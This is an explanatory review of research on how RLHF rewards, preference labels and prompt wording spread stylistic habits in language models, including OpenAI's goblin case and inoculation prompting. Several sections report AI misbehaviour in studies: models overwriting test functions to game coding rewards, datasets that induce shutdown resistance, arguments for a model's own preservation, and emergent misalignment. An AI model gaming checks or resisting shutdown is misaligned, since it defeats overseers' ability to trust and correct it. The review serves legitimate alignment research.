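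When Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 answers with similar content, it chose the version without the word 79.4% of the time, so it did not favour the word itself. Even so, the word appeared only in the chosen answer in 41.21% of the preference pairs and only in the rejected answer in 0.12%. Human labellers produced the same pattern. Twenty people picked the best and worst of four answers. Across the 993 usable prompts, the word appeared only in the best answer 36.05% of the time and only in the worst 1.31%.

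The reward model, by contrast, did learn to prefer the word. On 1,000 new pairs with similar content, it scored the version with the word higher 76.9% of the time, and the average scores were 5.84 with the word and 5.23 without it. This gap of 0.61 is modest, but the KL penalty in these runs was tiny, with $\beta = 0.001$. The exponent $d/\beta$ in the odds formula is therefore 610, whereas the same gap at $\beta = 0.1$ would give 6.1. With $\beta = 0.001$, the optimal policy would use the word in practically every answer even if the gap were a hundred times smaller. The PPO result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen under a penalty of ordinary strength.

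The word also tended to appear in better answers. Among the prepared model's own answers, those with the word scored 6.57 on average and those without it scored −1.91, a difference of about 8.5 points. PPO would therefore have moved the policy towards answers with the word even if the reward model had given the word itself no weight. A result of 1.00 thus reflects both the reward model's bias and the link between the word and answer quality in the policy.

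### Separating the causes

Hahm and colleagues varied one factor at a time, mostly using best-of-N sampling. Only the main experiment and the two clean models in the table below used PPO.

| Condition | Method | Share with "AI" before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | PPO | 19.4% | 100% |
| Main experiment | best of 16 | 20% | 60% |
| Answers with the word only slightly better | best of 16 | 11.0% | 33.2% |
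| Answers of similar quality | best of 16 | — | no increase |
| No triggering phrase | best of 16 | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Clean Qwen3-4B, biased reward model | PPO | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| Clean Llama-3.2-3B, biased reward model | PPO | 11.0% | 15.0% |

When answers with and without the word had similar quality, the word did not spread. In that condition, the word appeared only in the rejected answer in 9.21% of preference pairs and only in the chosen answer in 5.74%, so the labels slightly discouraged it. The pipeline therefore does not amplify every frequent word regardless of quality.

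The condition with a slight quality advantage is more relevant to real models, whose good and bad answers rarely differ as much as in the main experiment. In this condition, both versions of an answer might give risky advice, but the one containing the word would be a little less harmful. The word's share still tripled. A preference label records which answer won but not by how much, so a small advantage that nearly always decides the comparison can produce labels almost as one-sided as a large advantage does. When only one answer in a pair had the word, that answer was chosen 97% of the time, compared with more than 99% in the main experiment. Pairing the best of four answers with the worst probably made the labels more consistent than comparing two random answers would have.

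The triggering phrase was not essential. Hahm and colleagues also prepared a model that linked the word to quality on every prompt, and best-of-N raised the share of responses containing the word from 45.4% to 65.0% with two samples and 81.6% with four. These shares are not far from the maximum possible, which would be 70% and 91% if every prompt had the same starting share and a response with the word was always chosen over one without it.

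The word also spread under reward models that did not favor it. Hahm and colleagues tried four well-rated reward models from outside the experiment, including Skywork-Reward-V2. On pairs with similar content, these models scored the version with the word higher only 13% to 30% of the time. Yet best-of-N sampling with each of them made the word more common, because the prepared model's answers with the word were so much better than those without it. Skywork's average score was −6.3 for answers with the word and −37.4 for answers without it. A minimal-edit test would have predicted that these reward models would make the word less common, because it measures the reward for the feature alone, whereas selection acts on whole answers, including everything that tends to come with the feature.

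### Clean models and a biased reward

Hahm and colleagues also ran PPO on two clean models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, which they had fine-tuned on ordinary conversations without linking the word to quality. They built the reward models from the prepared model's preference pairs, so any increase in the word's use should come from the preference the reward model acquired.

The word's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. Both increases are much smaller than those in the main experiment, which suggests that the larger increases came mostly from the link between the word and quality in the starting policy. If each share comes from 500 answers, as in the main experiment, the difference is about five standard errors for Qwen and about two for Llama, so the Llama result could be chance. Both comparisons use the checkpoint with the highest win rate, so they do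 not measure how far the word would have spread by the end of training.

The starting models' better answers may also have already used the word more often. To check, Hahm and colleagues applied best-of-N sampling with one of the outside reward models. The word's share fell between four and sixteen samples, from 15.6% to 13.4% for Qwen and from 17.6% to 14.8% for Llama. But the shares at four samples were already higher than the 10.0% and 11.0% at the start of PPO. If the prompts were comparable, choosing the best of four made the word more common, which would mean that these models' better answers used it somewhat more often. An otherwise identical PPO run, using a reward model trained on unbiased pairs, would have settled the question.

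Hahm and colleagues also mixed biased pairs into ordinary preference data. With best-of-N sampling, the word did not spread when biased pairs made up 3% of the mixture, but at 5% it spread about as much as with the full biased dataset. Zhang and colleagues had shifted a reward model's preference for lists with biased pairs making up only 0.14% of the data. The two studies measured different things, but the kind of pair may explain much of the contrast. The answers in Zhang's added pairs differed only in formatting, whereas the chosen answers in Hahm's biased pairs were also better, so the reward model could predict many of the labels without relying on the word.

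Hahm and colleagues deliberately created a very strong link between the habit and quality. The mechanism does not require intent, but they leave open whether ordinary training ever produces such a strong link by accident. The evidence for the mechanism is fairly good, since the word spread only when it accompanied quality. The size of the effect under PPO is much less certain, because the main run had an unusually weak penalty and its only baseline was the model before RL.

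### Whether the drift stays stylistic

In Hahm and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N sampling also amplified nine habits of content, including praise for Nike and arguments for the model's own preservation. The training examples already contained the unwanted content, so these experiments don't show whether a purely stylistic change can shift a model's opinions. The available evidence on that question comes from supervised fine-tuning instead of PPO.

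In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini used the style of Donald Trump's tweets to rephrase 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace. It then rated nearly all the rephrased excerpts as politically neutral, and more of the rest as left-wing than right-wing. After fine-tuning on this text, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the political compass test, a questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social scale. Mixing in an equal amount of the original text reduced the shift but did not remove it.

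A likely explanation is that the model associates the style with a particular speaker. GPT-4.1 had already learned how Trump writes and what he thinks, so training it to write like him may have made it more likely to answer like him. Bold text and bullets are not associated with any particular person, so they may not bring a set of opinions with them. The rephrasing could also have introduced other traces of GPT-4o-mini's writing. Rephrasing the essay in the style of a public figure with different politics would test both ideas, since a shift due to the speaker should change direction.

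Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers to political questionnaires for reasons unrelated to a persona. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to favour certain sports teams changed its political answers without a clear partisan direction. The models may simply have learned to voice opinions of any kind. Training on emphatic tweets could have a similar effect, so stronger answers on a questionnaire don't necessarily mean that the model has adopted new political views.

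Training that changes the content of responses on one subject can also affect answers on others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), versions of GPT-4.1 trained only on economics text with a political slant also changed their answers on other topics. Right-leaning versions shifted on race, and left-leaning ones became more open to political violence. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) found that training several models to express unpopular aesthetic tastes led to broadly harmful behaviour. Further comparisons suggested that the unpopularity of the tastes was the cause. A taste in art is closer to style than a view on taxes is, but training a model to express one still changes the content of its responses.

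In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 small fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but cause a chosen behaviour on other prompts. Most contain about 150 prompts and responses. The datasets cover eight behaviours, including acting distressed, resisting shutdown and speaking as if in the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers, yet the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

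The search used a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets also increased the chosen behaviour in all five of the other Qwen and Llama models that Ye and colleagues tested, which had up to 14 billion parameters. Reading the data was only a limited guide to its effects. In 63% of trials, 21 machine-learning researchers correctly named a behaviour that the dataset caused, compared with 50% for random guessing. A frontier model from OpenAI succeeded in 86%, although much of its advantage came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which most of the datasets in the study caused.

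These datasets show that harmless-looking text can affect seemingly unrelated behavior, but not how often it does, because the search kept only datasets that produced such effects. The increases were often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning. The researchers also did not hold content fixed while changing style, so any of the effects could come from the content of the answers.

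Supervised fine-tuning trains a model directly on the restyled text. For style to affect opinions under PPO, the reward would have to favour a style that the policy sometimes writes, and the shared weights would have to connect that style to opinions. None of the PPO experiments on length, formatting or the keyword tested for political views, though a few measured other effects. Zhang and colleagues' PPO policy scored 73.6% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, down from 76.9% before RL, but they had no matching PPO run on clean data, so the fall could be an effect of PPO itself. When Wang and colleagues swapped labels to favour longer answers to all questions, the share of harmful answers was 9.90%, compared with 7.41% for a matching run on clean data. The swapped labels had originally marked which answer was safer, so the increase may come from the lost safety information rather than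 the longer answers.

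## Training runs that change the prompts

The most direct way to test the effect of prompt style would be to rewrite a pool of prompts in slang, for example, run PPO on it with the same reward model, and compare the resulting policy with one trained on the original prompts. No published study appears to have done this for slang, politeness, dialect, length or templates. The closest experiments changed which prompts were in the pool, changed the wording only at test time, or added instructions to the training prompts, and most of them used an algorithm other than PPO.

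*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports the experiment closest in design, using OpenVLA, a robot model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on paraphrased instructions and a matched control on the original ones, with the same correct movements for both. The control's success rate was 32 points lower on paraphrases than on the original wording, while the paraphrase-trained copy did about equally well on both. A second pair of runs gave a similar result. Changing only the wording of the training instructions therefore changed how the model handled other wordings. But the training was supervised, so there was no reward to exploit, and these test paraphrases had also appeared in the training data.

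### Which prompts invite reward hacking

A larger prompt pool does not necessarily produce a better policy. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a PPO run at ByteDance that added five million new prompts to one million existing ones. The extra prompts brought no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined. The researchers attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. The policy had learned to write certain syntactic patterns that the reward model scored too highly.

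For code and mathematics, the reward came from automatic checks or a comparison with a known solution. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, a language model compared the policy's answer with a reference answer, the best of several from the fine-tuned model. A score of 0.5 meant the two answers were equally good.

About 90% of the new prompts led to scores above 0.5. This is suspiciously high, since a new answer from the fine-tuned model should beat the best of, say, five earlier ones only about one time in six. When Shen and colleagues read the high-scoring answers, they found that many exploited the reward model and were worse than the references. Reward hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

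Their selection method, Pre-PPO, keeps only the new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects. They used a model with about 25 billion parameters to select the lowest-scoring 10%, added these prompts to the original million, and trained again. For a model with about 150 billion parameters, this raised the overall score on the harder of two test sets from 34.0 to 35.1. With the smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%.

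The order of the prompts also mattered. When training began with code and mathematics and added other subjects later, the smaller model's coding score passed the baseline's plateau within 1,000 steps. With both changes, human evaluators rated the larger model at 67.6, compared with 64.4 for PPO on the original pool.

The mix and order of prompts would not affect a fully flexible policy trained to its optimum, so the ByteDance results are probably due to shared weights, unfinished training or both.

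Shen and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and measured how much their text differed. On open-ended tasks, the reward model gave clearly different scores to answers whose text differed a lot, but similar scores to answers whose text differed only a little. Pre-PPO removed many of the creative-writing and role-play prompts that produced such large differences, and the policy's answers to these tasks then stayed more varied. The study did not count bullets or bold text, but reformatting an answer changes much of its text and little of its content, so a reward model of this kind may respond strongly to formatting.

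Amazon researchers had similar trouble with prompts when they used GRPO. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open training recipe for a 106-billion-parameter model. The recipe's last stage is reinforcement learning against a Skywork reward model, with prompts from a public preference dataset. The team first tried Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset unfiltered, and other abilities declined noticeably, especially coding and instruction following. Prompts from HelpSteer3 were more varied, but the reward model could not score the answers reliably. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

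The final run used 75,815 of the 112,052 examples in Anthropic's dataset, after a filter removed examples whose stored responses were missing, empty or otherwise degenerate. The training itself used only the prompts. Other abilities the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points in that run. Chang and colleagues do not explain why the prompts attached to bad responses did harm, and they give no figures for the failed runs. The final run also had a length penalty, so the filter may not account for the whole recovery.

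Prompt sets also differ in difficulty. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO on curated, mixed and easy problems. Training on curated and mixed problems led to about the same test accuracy, while training on easy problems led to accuracy 4.4 points lower than training on mixed ones. Replacing GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own successful answers, lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points on the same prompts. The choice of prompts therefore mattered less than the algorithm in this experiment, though neither comparison involved style.

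### Reward models that overlook the prompt

Rewording a prompt can change which answers the reward model scores higher, if the reward model takes the prompt into account. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, found that some reward models barely do. Their test, Contrast Instructions, pairs similar prompts that need different answers. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue).

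A reward model given one of the two prompts should score that prompt's answer above the other prompt's answer. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B did this 53.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three of the researchers judged 100 examples and were right about 83% of the time. The same reward models picked the preferred answer in 75.6% of ordinary preference pairs, so they had apparently learned what good answers look like without learning to check whether an answer fits the question.

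Shen and colleagues also kept the answer fixed and tested whether reward models scored it higher with its own prompt than with the similar one. The models did so 49.4% of the time. This result is less worrying because Bradley–Terry training doesn't require scores to be comparable between prompts.

A reward model that hardly distinguishes two colour models may also be insensitive to the difference between slang and formal English. Rewording the prompt pool would then leave its preferences unchanged, but it would also favour the same formatting for packing lists and condolence notes. A reward model that is insensitive to meaning may still be sensitive to form, though, and paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of most reward models in reWordBench.

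Shen and colleagues ran PPO twice on questions from Stack Exchange, once with an ordinary reward model and once with a reward model they had trained further on contrasting prompts. On 500 test questions, people preferred the second policy's answer 42.2% of the time and the first policy's 31.1% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. The gap is nearly three standard errors, but each reward model was used in only one training run. Usefulness ratings rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, while relevance and factual accuracy hardly changed.

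Both policies trained on the same kind of prompts, so the experiment shows that a reward model's attention to the prompt affects what PPO produces. It did not test the effect of changing the prompts while keeping the reward model the same.

### Policies tied to the wording of their training prompts

Reinforcement learning can also make a model depend on the wording it trained on. *PromptRL* (2026) tests an image generator trained with FlowGRPO, a version of GRPO for such models. On GenEval, which checks whether an image shows what the prompt requested, this generator scored 0.92 with the original prompts and 0.81 after a language model paraphrased them. The pretrained generator Stable Diffusion 3 did as well or better with paraphrases, so the drop was not simply because the paraphrases were harder to follow.

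The paraphrases are outside the prompt pool, so a fully flexible policy would show no benefit from training on them, while a policy that ignored wording entirely would show the full benefit. The fall of 0.11 suggests that part, but not all, of the benefit depends on the original wording. The paper attributes the fall to memorised surface features and reports that standard regularization does not prevent it.

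Small language models were less sensitive to the wording of prompts in another experiment. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used GRPO to train models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters to present several viewpoints on a topic. It then tested them with prompts phrased as friendly questions, requests for arguments on both sides, or short commands, and reports that accuracy stayed nearly constant. The three fixed templates may be easier to handle than free paraphrases. Both experiments changed the wording only during testing and measured how well the models performed, so neither shows whether rewording the training prompts would change the style of the answers.

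### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Some experiments changed the training prompts by adding an instruction. *Inoculation prompting* adds a request for an unwanted behaviour to every training prompt, then omits the request after training. Anthropic presents this method as a way to control what a model learns from flawed data when better oversight would be difficult or expensive.

The method can separate two features of style. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) studies fine-tuning on answers written in Spanish and in all capital letters, which would normally teach a model both habits. In one example, the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." to the training data. When tested without that instruction, the model wrote in capitals but still answered in English.

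A common explanation is that the instruction *explains away* the unwanted behaviour, so training changes the model less. Suppose 90% of the training answers have bullets, but the starting model uses them only 20% of the time. To match the data, supervised fine-tuning has to raise the log-odds of bullets from −1.4 to 2.2, an increase of 3.6. Now suppose every prompt includes "Answer in bullet points", and this alone raises the model's share to 80%, or log-odds of 1.4. Training then has to add only 0.8. If that change carries over fully to prompts without the instruction, the model will use bullets in 36% of its ordinary answers instead of 90%. If the instruction alone had raised the share to 90%, training would not have needed to raise the log-odds at all.

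Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a more formal version. They start from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective and treat the reward as a sum of contributions from separate concepts:

$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x)$$

Here $c_i$ measures how strongly the response shows concept $i$, such as formality or agreement with the user, and $K(x)$ depends only on the prompt. An instruction to show one of these concepts makes responses that show it more likely. Training can then link the concept to the instruction, so that what the model learns for ordinary prompts reflects the rest of the reward.

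Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea with DPO on Llama-3.1-8B. They altered 5% of the training data to favour one of several traits, including formality, cheerfulness and frequent mentions of goblins. Training on the altered data made the traits more common, but requesting the trait in the training prompts substantially reduced this effect. This is good evidence that the method can limit stylistic habits, though the test used DPO and deliberately altered responses.

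The argument is less straightforward for PPO because the policy has no fixed share of bulleted answers to match. If the reference policy also receives the instruction, the odds formula gives the same multiplier with and without it. With a reward gap of 0.61 and $\beta = 0.5$, training to the optimum raises the share of bullets from 20% to 46% on ordinary prompts and from 90% to 97% on prompts with the instruction. The log-odds of bullets rise by 1.2 in both cases, so the instruction does not make that increase any smaller.

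An instruction could still help in a run that stops early. If bullets appear in 99% of sampled answers, there are few plain answers to compare them with, so the log-odds of bullets initially rise about sixteen times more slowly than if bullets appear in 20%. Inoculation in reinforcement learning should therefore work best when the instruction makes the behaviour nearly universal from the start. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier evidence from supervised fine-tuning that instructions which elicit a behaviour more strongly also protect against it better.

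Researchers have also proposed that an instruction works by giving permission, because a model that cheats when asked to is following instructions and so is less likely to become disobedient in general. A member of one of the original projects argues against this in a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*. They offer an account closer to explaining away, in which the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not need to strengthen the bad behaviour.

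### Results in reinforcement learning

Most of the reinforcement learning experiments are about cheating on programming tasks. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B could earn the reward on programming problems by overwriting the function that tested its code. It did this in 0.09% of answers before training and about 79% after 200 steps of GRPO. A baseline trained without the loophole almost never cheated.

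Instructions that encouraged passing the tests or exploiting loopholes gave modest protection. The researchers trained each version three times. Once they removed the instruction, some of the resulting models rarely cheated, while others cheated nearly all the time. The instruction that protected best also reduced coding performance the most.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar outcome with the same model and loophole. After training on prompts that instructed it to cheat, the model still cheated in 23% to 45% of its answers, depending on the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) at test time. The estimates have wide error margins, but the model clearly cheated even on prompts without the instruction.

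*Countdown-Code* (2026) found much stronger protection on arithmetic puzzles. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, cheated nearly every time during training with the instruction and almost never after it was removed. Both the tasks and the instructions differ from those in the Qwen3-4B experiments, so it is unclear why the results differ. Measuring how often each instruction produces cheating before training would help test whether explaining away accounts for the difference.

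According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), Anthropic used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup safeguard for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had earlier tested the method in production reinforcement learning, to see whether a model that learns to cheat also becomes misaligned in other ways. *Steering RL Training* points out that inoculation reduced this wider misalignment, but that the test did not examine whether the model kept cheating. An instruction could plausibly reduce the wider misalignment without stopping the cheating.

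In a related method, recontextualization, the model writes its answer under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on that answer under a prompt that permits it. If misbehaviour is more likely under the permissive prompt than in the sampled answers, training on those answers should reduce it. Changing the prompt complicates PPO's clipping, because the two probabilities in the clipped ratio would come from different prompts.

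### Meaning and mere wording

Inoculation is evidence about prompt style only if some of its effect comes from the prompt's wording rather than its meaning. *Inoculation Prompting* found that meaning was essential in an experiment where fine-tuning on insecure code made models misaligned in other ways. Instructions that described the behaviour reduced this misalignment, but a placebo that closely resembled one of them did not. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also reports that instructions requesting the trait outperformed placebos. The strongest of these instructions lowered the rate of misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

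Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that irrelevant prompts can have an effect too. They repeated seven supervised fine-tuning experiments and added fixed statements such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise" to the training prompts. A model can learn to show a new trait mainly when that statement is present, so the trait seems weaker when testers leave the statement out. Riché and Warncke call this *conditionalization*. The table gives their ratings for six of the experiments; the seventh was inconclusive.

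| Training data | Irrelevant prompt weakened some traits | Inoculation weakened the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of traits, such as French and playfulness | strongly | strongly |
| Spanish and capital letters | no | strongly |
| Bad medical advice | moderately | strongly |
| Insecure code | moderately | strongly |
| Reward hacking | moderately | strongly |
| Replies in online arguments | moderately | moderately |

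The comparison that came closest to changing only style used two ordinary system prompts. The researchers trained models on insecure code with Qwen's default system prompt, which names the model and its maker and calls it a helpful assistant, then tested them with "You are a helpful assistant." These models gave fewer misaligned answers than models trained and tested with the same prompt. The system prompt had almost no bearing on the task, but changing it hid part of what the models had learned.

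Varying the wording had the opposite effect. When Riché and Warncke replaced a fixed instruction with thousands of paraphrases, the wanted trait usually returned, but the unwanted trait often did too. Paraphrasing makes conditionalization harder because the model has to rely on the meaning the paraphrases share and can't tie its behavior to particular words, as it can with a single wording.

These findings are suggestive but imprecise. Each result comes from one training run, and in the experiments on medical advice and insecure code, only one of the irrelevant prompts had a clear effect. Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of inoculation's effect comes from conditionalization, but they conclude that when the method works well, most of its effect comes from the meaning of the instruction. A commenter on their post reported similar results from irrelevant prompts in some recontextualization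 experiments.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, found no such effect in a larger model. Before the main fine-tuning, they taught a 120-billion-parameter model that unsafe behaviour belonged to a mode with an invented name. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice, with a system prompt stating that the mode was active. Outside that mode, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had received the same system prompt without learning what the name meant. The prompt alone did not reduce misalignment compared with fine-tuning without a system prompt.

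In the same experiment, O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the risky advice in German, capital letters, Shakespearean English or verse, and left the users' questions unchanged. The models still picked up these styles to some degree, even when the intervention made them less likely to give risky advice. An instruction against harmful content therefore does not stop a style from spreading. To keep a model from using bullets by habit, developers would probably have to ask for bullets in the training instruction.

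### Traits that come back

Inoculation ties a behaviour to a prompt, so similar prompts can bring it back. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) improves the method by mixing in clean examples under neutral, unrelated and negated prompts, so that fewer prompts trigger the behaviour. Africa and Holmes used this version to fine-tune three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters on harmful advice and other unwanted traits. In the cases where the comparison was informative, 12% to 32% of answers to unrelated questions were still misaligned when a user typed the original instruction.

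Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with a new token that users cannot type, and removed the token before deployment. Typing the English instruction then produced misaligned answers at most 8% of the time. When they used the models' weights to search for prompts automatically, part of the behaviour returned in two of the three models. They conclude that the method hides the behaviour without deleting it. The method also failed on sycophancy and harassment. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* gives one reason ordinary inoculation also struggles with sycophancy. A model must correct a user's false claim as well as stop agreeing with it, and inoculation rarely taught models to make the correction.

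A prompt can bring a trait back without sharing the instruction's meaning. Africa and Holmes cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which statements resembling an inoculation prompt triggered misalignment even when they meant the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the internal activity they produced in the model. More of the trait returned when that activity was more similar to the activity in training, and this similarity predicted the result better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

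### The predicted routes

Shared weights explain much of this evidence. The theory predicted that drift would be larger on prompts resembling the altered ones, and the traits that inoculation suppresses do return under such prompts. The study of internal activity suggests a way to refine this prediction for style, which is to measure, before running PPO, how differently the starting model represents the slang and formal versions of the same request. If the two representations are nearly identical, habits learned in slang should carry over to formal requests. Changes during training in how the model represents prompts may also matter, since *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports that penalising such changes kept hacking below 3%.

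Policies trained on different prompt pools may differ because training stopped too early. That would fit the ByteDance finding that the order of prompts mattered, but no one seems to have trained policies on two prompt pools for longer to see whether they converge. There is even less evidence about the reward model's role, and none of these experiments measured whether a policy mirrors the style of a request.

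Conditionalization adds a possibility that the earlier predictions left out. Suppose ordinary PPO raises the share of bulleted answers to formal requests from 12% to 20%. A policy trained only on slang might learn to use bullets just as often, but partly as a response to slang, so that its share on formal requests reaches only 15%. The drift would then be −5 points, even though slang had not made bullets less rewarding. An experimenter who tested only formal requests could wrongly conclude that slang prompts teach a model to write more plainly. Testing both policies on both kinds of request would reveal this mistake.

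## Style drift in deployed models

The controlled experiments mostly used small models and changed one influence at a time. Companies train deployed models on many rewards at once, often over several rounds, and no company appears to have published an otherwise identical model trained without the suspected influence. Developers therefore have to infer the cause of a habit from training records and the timing of changes, while outsiders usually have only the model's output.

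### A reward for nerdiness

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in their metaphors. After users complained in November 2025 that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These percentages don't show how rare the words were to begin with, and OpenAI was not greatly alarmed at the time.

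GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase and the first clue to its cause. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the system prompt for the "Nerdy" one asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who would undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of all other settings combined. If the model had picked up the word from an internet trend, the mentions would probably have been spread more evenly across personalities.

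The prompt alone could explain some of this concentration. To check whether training also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

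That figure measures how consistent the preference was, not how large. The outputs also weren't minimal-edit pairs, and an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout. The reward may have favoured creatures themselves, or it may have favoured playfulness and made creatures more common as a side effect, as happened with the word "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' experiments. Rescoring the same answers with "goblin" replaced by a plainer word would distinguish these explanations. The remedy depends on which is right, because a reward for playfulness could soon promote another tic.

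### From Nerdy answers to ordinary ones

The reward applied only to samples with the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that the rate of goblin mentions rose over training by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

A fully flexible policy would have kept the word's rate flat without the Nerdy prompt, since the Nerdy reward did not apply there. If each update instead raised the log-odds of a rare word by the same amount whatever the system prompt, both rates would grow by nearly the same factor. For example, if the rate rose from 1% to 5% in Nerdy answers and started 78 times lower in other answers, it would rise from about 0.013% to 0.064% in the others. One would therefore expect near-equal relative growth if the model learned to favour the word without tying it to the Nerdy prompt.

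A second reward that favoured mentions of creatures on ordinary prompts could produce the same curves. The audit makes this less likely, because the Nerdy reward stood out immediately, but only a training run without the Nerdy reward could rule it out. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

The Nerdy prompt probably worked poorly as an inoculation prompt against the habit, even though every rewarded sample came with its request for playfulness. The published part of the prompt doesn't mention creatures, and they were probably still rare in responses to it when training began. An instruction gives little protection against a habit it seldom elicits.

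OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through supervised fine-tuning. Some of the playful answers that earn reward contain the tic, so it becomes more common in the model's answers. Developers then use some of those answers as fine-tuning data, so the next model starts out using the tic more often. If two successive generations of training each made a rare word 2.75 times as common, the word would end up about 7.6 times as common as it was originally. If the answers were also stored without their Nerdy prompt, fine-tuning would teach the model to use the tic by default.

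A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. These examples show that the loop could operate, but not how much of the increase it caused.

### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This drop did not require retraining, because total mentions would fall by about two thirds if former Nerdy users began to see them at the same rate as other users.

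OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures from later training and filtered out data containing creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when Nerdy was excluded from the comparison. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the instruction forbade talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

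GPT-5.5 is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. The cause is less clear, because the model could have acquired the habit from its fine-tuning data, from the reward before it was removed, or from both. The two remedies were also applied together, so if a later model lacked the goblin habit, it would be unclear which remedy had worked. Filtering alone may not be enough, as Zhang and colleagues found with formatting.

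### What might decide whether a trait spreads

Anthropic's experience with its Claude models seems to point the other way. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

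Some of the conflict may come from whether the change is measured in relative or absolute terms. In the invented figures above, both rates rise fivefold, but the increase is 4 percentage points with the Nerdy prompt and 0.05 points without it. A team that tested a few hundred ordinary conversations would probably conclude that the trait had not spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and at that scale people notice a word that appears in one answer in 1,500.

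Formatting and favourite words may also spread more easily than character does, because they depend less on the subject. Similarly, a model can put a goblin into a metaphor on almost any subject, and this rarely makes the answer worse. Candour about mistakes requires different conduct when the subject is a failed test than when it is a doubtful diagnosis, and practice in the first situation may not help much in the second.

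Competing rewards could also matter. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that any reward penalised mentions of goblins in ordinary answers, but a model can receive less reward for being cautious or candid when a task rewards only completion. Training on such tasks could then undo the effects of character training outside its original context.

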